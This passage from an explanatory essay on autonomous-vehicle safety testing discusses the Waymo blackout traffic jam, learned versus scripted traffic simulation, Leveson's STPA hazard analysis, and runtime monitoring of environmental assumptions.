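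A model would have needed many cars with the same software, an event that turns off many traffic lights at once, and a queue of requests to a limited remote staff to show the traffic jam. It would also have needed human drivers, because stationary robotaxis slow the traffic around them, and a confusing junction may prompt further requests. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so the model should include the connection to the remote staff. The specification would have needed a rule against blocking junctions and emergency vehicles, because a stationary car satisfies most rules about collisions.

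A written scenario can represent all of this, with the queue as a single shared variable. Running 400 copies of the driving software with rendered camera images would take a great deal of computation, but a much coarser simulator, in which cars move from junction to junction and sometimes need help, would be enough. Detailed tests of one car at dark traffic lights could supply r. The hard part would have been thinking to connect the two models before the power cut.

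Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars need fewer confirmations. These measures would help in another power cut, but fleets have since had other problems. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymos stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power and had to be towed. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes such problems to the new situations its cars keep encountering as the company expands, by then to 15 American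 cities.

### Traffic learned from data

Engineers can train a neural network on recorded traffic instead of writing rules for each driver. The network receives a map and the recent movements of all road users, and returns a probability distribution over what each of them does next. The simulator samples from this distribution, moves the road users accordingly, and repeats. A world model can also generate what the ego vehicle's sensors would receive, such as the next camera image.

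Such a network might learn the early slowing at a narrow gap without anyone describing it, and it can improve with more recordings. Rong and colleagues, of the University of Toronto and the self-driving company Waabi, argue that scenario languages lack this advantage because people have to keep extending them by hand to meet new real-world demands, and neither more data nor more computing power helps.

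A traffic model that is realistic in recorded situations may not be realistic in the unusual ones that testers want. Rong and colleagues note that learned models are designed to reproduce typical traffic, while many tests call for untypical behaviour. They report that ProSim, a learned traffic model that accepts instructions in words, can't produce interactions as complex as a cut-in or an overtaking manoeuvre, and that such a network may not follow all of its instructions. In one of their comparisons, the description required the vehicle controlled by the learned model to accelerate past the point where its path crossed another vehicle's, but it didn't. The crash generators whose adversaries kept accelerating until impact had a related problem.

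A common test of realism is to give the model the beginning of a recording, let it generate several continuations, and measure how well they match the rest of the recording. The score is an average, so like the representativeness score for generated braking scenarios, it barely changes when rare events are missing. The recordings are also usually only seconds long, so the score doesn't measure how drivers adapt over months.

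Learned models also make assumptions harder to read. A colleague can find a braking assumption such as `Range(2, 6)` in a Scenic program and object to it. A neural network spreads the corresponding assumption over a very large number of weights, and the only way to discover it is to generate traffic and measure the braking. However, a Scenic program also relies on a simulator that nobody can fully analyse, so some of its assumptions are hard to read too.

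A neural network that generates traffic behavior also defines probabilities, but they are harder to control than those in a written scenario. If the network returns a distribution for every move, a tester can calculate importance weights from it. But no line of code sets cut-ins to 3% of encounters, so to change their frequency the tester has to retrain or steer the network and then count cut-ins again. With a world model that generates images, even calculating the probability of a single run may be impractical.

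Combining written and learned models recovers some of this control. A Scenic program could set the starting scene and the moment when a lorry brakes, while a network controls the other vehicles. Scenic already permits this, because a behaviour can call a network at each step and an interrupt can take over from it. Liu and colleagues' simulation similarly adds explicit probabilities of human error to a model based on ordinary driving data. In Rong and colleagues' method, a person can read and correct the language model's constraints before the solver uses them.

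Combining a scenario program with a neural network that simulates the surrounding drivers can fail where the two interact. If the program makes a lorry brake in a way that never occurs in the recordings used to train the network, the network has to extrapolate how those drivers would react. The part of the run that matters most to the tester may then be supported by the least data.

### The dispute over explicit models

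Fremont and colleagues call environment models "essential for any formal analysis". In their view, a scenario program specifies the distribution of environments in which the system should work correctly with high probability. A learned traffic model can replace the program for estimating failure rates, but the tested claim then depends on a network whose assumptions nobody can read.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Nancy Leveson of MIT argues that many losses now come from interactions between parts that all work as designed, and that management and culture often allow these interactions. Her accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. It defines risk by how well controls enforce safety constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. The controllers include software, operators, managers and regulators.

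The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) states that analysing parts separately works only if the parts operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole. The system must also have no feedback loops, and its interactions must be examinable in pairs. The San Francisco traffic jam violated at least the feedback condition, since waiting cars caused congestion that affected other cars.

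Their handbook describes a close parallel on Washington state ferries. A car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When a ferry sailed with rental cars on board, every device worked as intended and disabled its car, and ferry traffic halted until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson's analysis of the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows why she looks beyond the equipment. Operators were warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had confirmed this, but nobody had repeated the tests after the catalyst's composition changed. As pressure rose, a protection system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, which trapped the gas. A simulation that made the same assumption about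 the catalyst would have shown a safe start-up.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly described the San Francisco episode in Fortune (2025) as a failure of operational management more than of the cars' software.

A scenario program can include organisations as well as cars, which answers part of Leveson's criticism. An author could model the remote staff as a queue and the managers as a delay, such as the 55 minutes between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. But such a delay doesn't explain why the managers took that long, and a model can't show whether the company would respond faster next time. Production pressure and poor training can affect almost any number in the program, and there is little data for estimating their effect.

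Leveson's method for finding hazards, STPA, also depends on what people think to include. A team draws the system's controllers and the links between them, lists control actions that could be unsafe, and then looks for scenarios that could lead to them. In Waymo's case, a late remote answer would naturally go on the list, but only if the team had included the remote staff in its drawing. Leveson cites a study of a fertiliser plant in which an expert team used HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for closing a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The study supports her criticism of older hazard analysis but doesn't compare STPA with simulation from a scenario language.

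The two approaches can work together. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) observes that STPA is relatively informal and has no automatic check for inconsistent or invalid assumptions. The paper proposes using a formal model to check that the safety constraints fit the assumptions, and simulation to search for conditions that violate the assumptions. STPA would thus supply interactions that a scenario author had not thought of, and simulation would test whether those interactions can cause harm.

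Disagreement remains about probability. Estimates of exposure make sense for frequent events such as cut-ins. Any probability given to a power cut across a third of a city is mostly a guess, and it is more useful to ask, as Leveson does, which control would stop the harm. But her approach supplies no number for deciding whether one braking system fails less often than another.

### Watching the assumptions on the road

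Seshia suggests working backwards from the system. Instead of describing everything the environment might do, an algorithm derives an assumption Ψ that is sufficient for safety, so that

Ψ ⇒ Φ

holds for the system, where Φ is the specification. The car then checks Ψ while it drives. Ideally Ψ is the weakest assumption that works. It must be quick to check, and it must fail early enough for the car to do something about it.

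In Seshia's example, a car drives at 20 m/s past a line of slow cars in the next lane and brakes if one of them moves into its path. He assumes a braking distance of 40 metres and concludes that the car is safe for the moment if the nearest slow car moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next one at less than 0.5 m/s. The others are beyond the braking distance. The car repeats this check every few milliseconds and doesn't need to know how likely a driver is to change lanes.

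The example derives Ψ from the wrong stopping time, so Ψ allows the second slow car twice the sideways speed it should. Seshia gives the car two seconds to stop, but a car that brakes evenly from 20 m/s over 40 metres needs four. At the limit of 0.5 m/s, the second slow car could move one metre sideways in two seconds. To keep it within one metre over four seconds, the limit would have to be 0.25 m/s.

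Seshia also describes an algorithm for a simpler world in which cars move between numbered squares. It treats the environment as an opponent and finds every way the opponent can force a violation. It then finds the lowest-weight set of moves to rule out, Ψ, that blocks every path to a violation at least T steps in advance. In one example, a car must keep another car in view while a third may block its line of sight. With T = 1, the algorithm found three moves to watch for, which gives the human driver at least one step of warning.

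Seshia acknowledges that this algorithm doesn't scale well to large problems, needs a world that can sensibly be divided into squares, and uses a highly simplified sensor model. The sensor model matters most for the open world, because a car can check only rules about objects it senses. Such a rule protects the car from all objects only if its sensors miss nothing relevant. If the lidar misses a cyclist, both the driving software and the monitor will treat the road as empty. Seshia expects sensors to be easier to model than environments because there are far fewer kinds of sensors.

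*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) similarly derives the weakest assumption about a neural perception network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe. Proving that the network always meets this assumption is infeasible, so a monitor checks the outputs during operation.

Monitors can also be wrong. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out that a monitor inside a program usually receives data about the environment only through an input library, which may change the data's format. They therefore add a second verification step before deployment to ensure that an alarm corresponds to a real violation of the assumption.

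In San Francisco, each car could have monitored the assumption that remote staff answer within, say, 30 seconds. The alarm would have come only after the car had stopped at the junction, and the car would still have needed something better to do than wait. Stopping is often a reasonable fallback for one car, but hundreds of cars stopping at once cause the traffic jam. A tester therefore also has to simulate the fallback for the whole fleet.

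Waymo's new alert monitors the fleet, so it can go off before most cars are stuck. Leveson proposes acting even earlier by using leading indicators, which are regular checks on the assumptions behind a design, such as whether the catalyst at Moerdijk was still the one that engineers had tested. For a robotaxi company, one indicator could be the number of cars per remote worker. In the invented example, five workers can support 300 cars in a blackout, or 60 each. A weekly check would have flagged the problem when the fleet passed 300 cars, before any blackout, provided that someone had already worked out how often the cars would need help during one.
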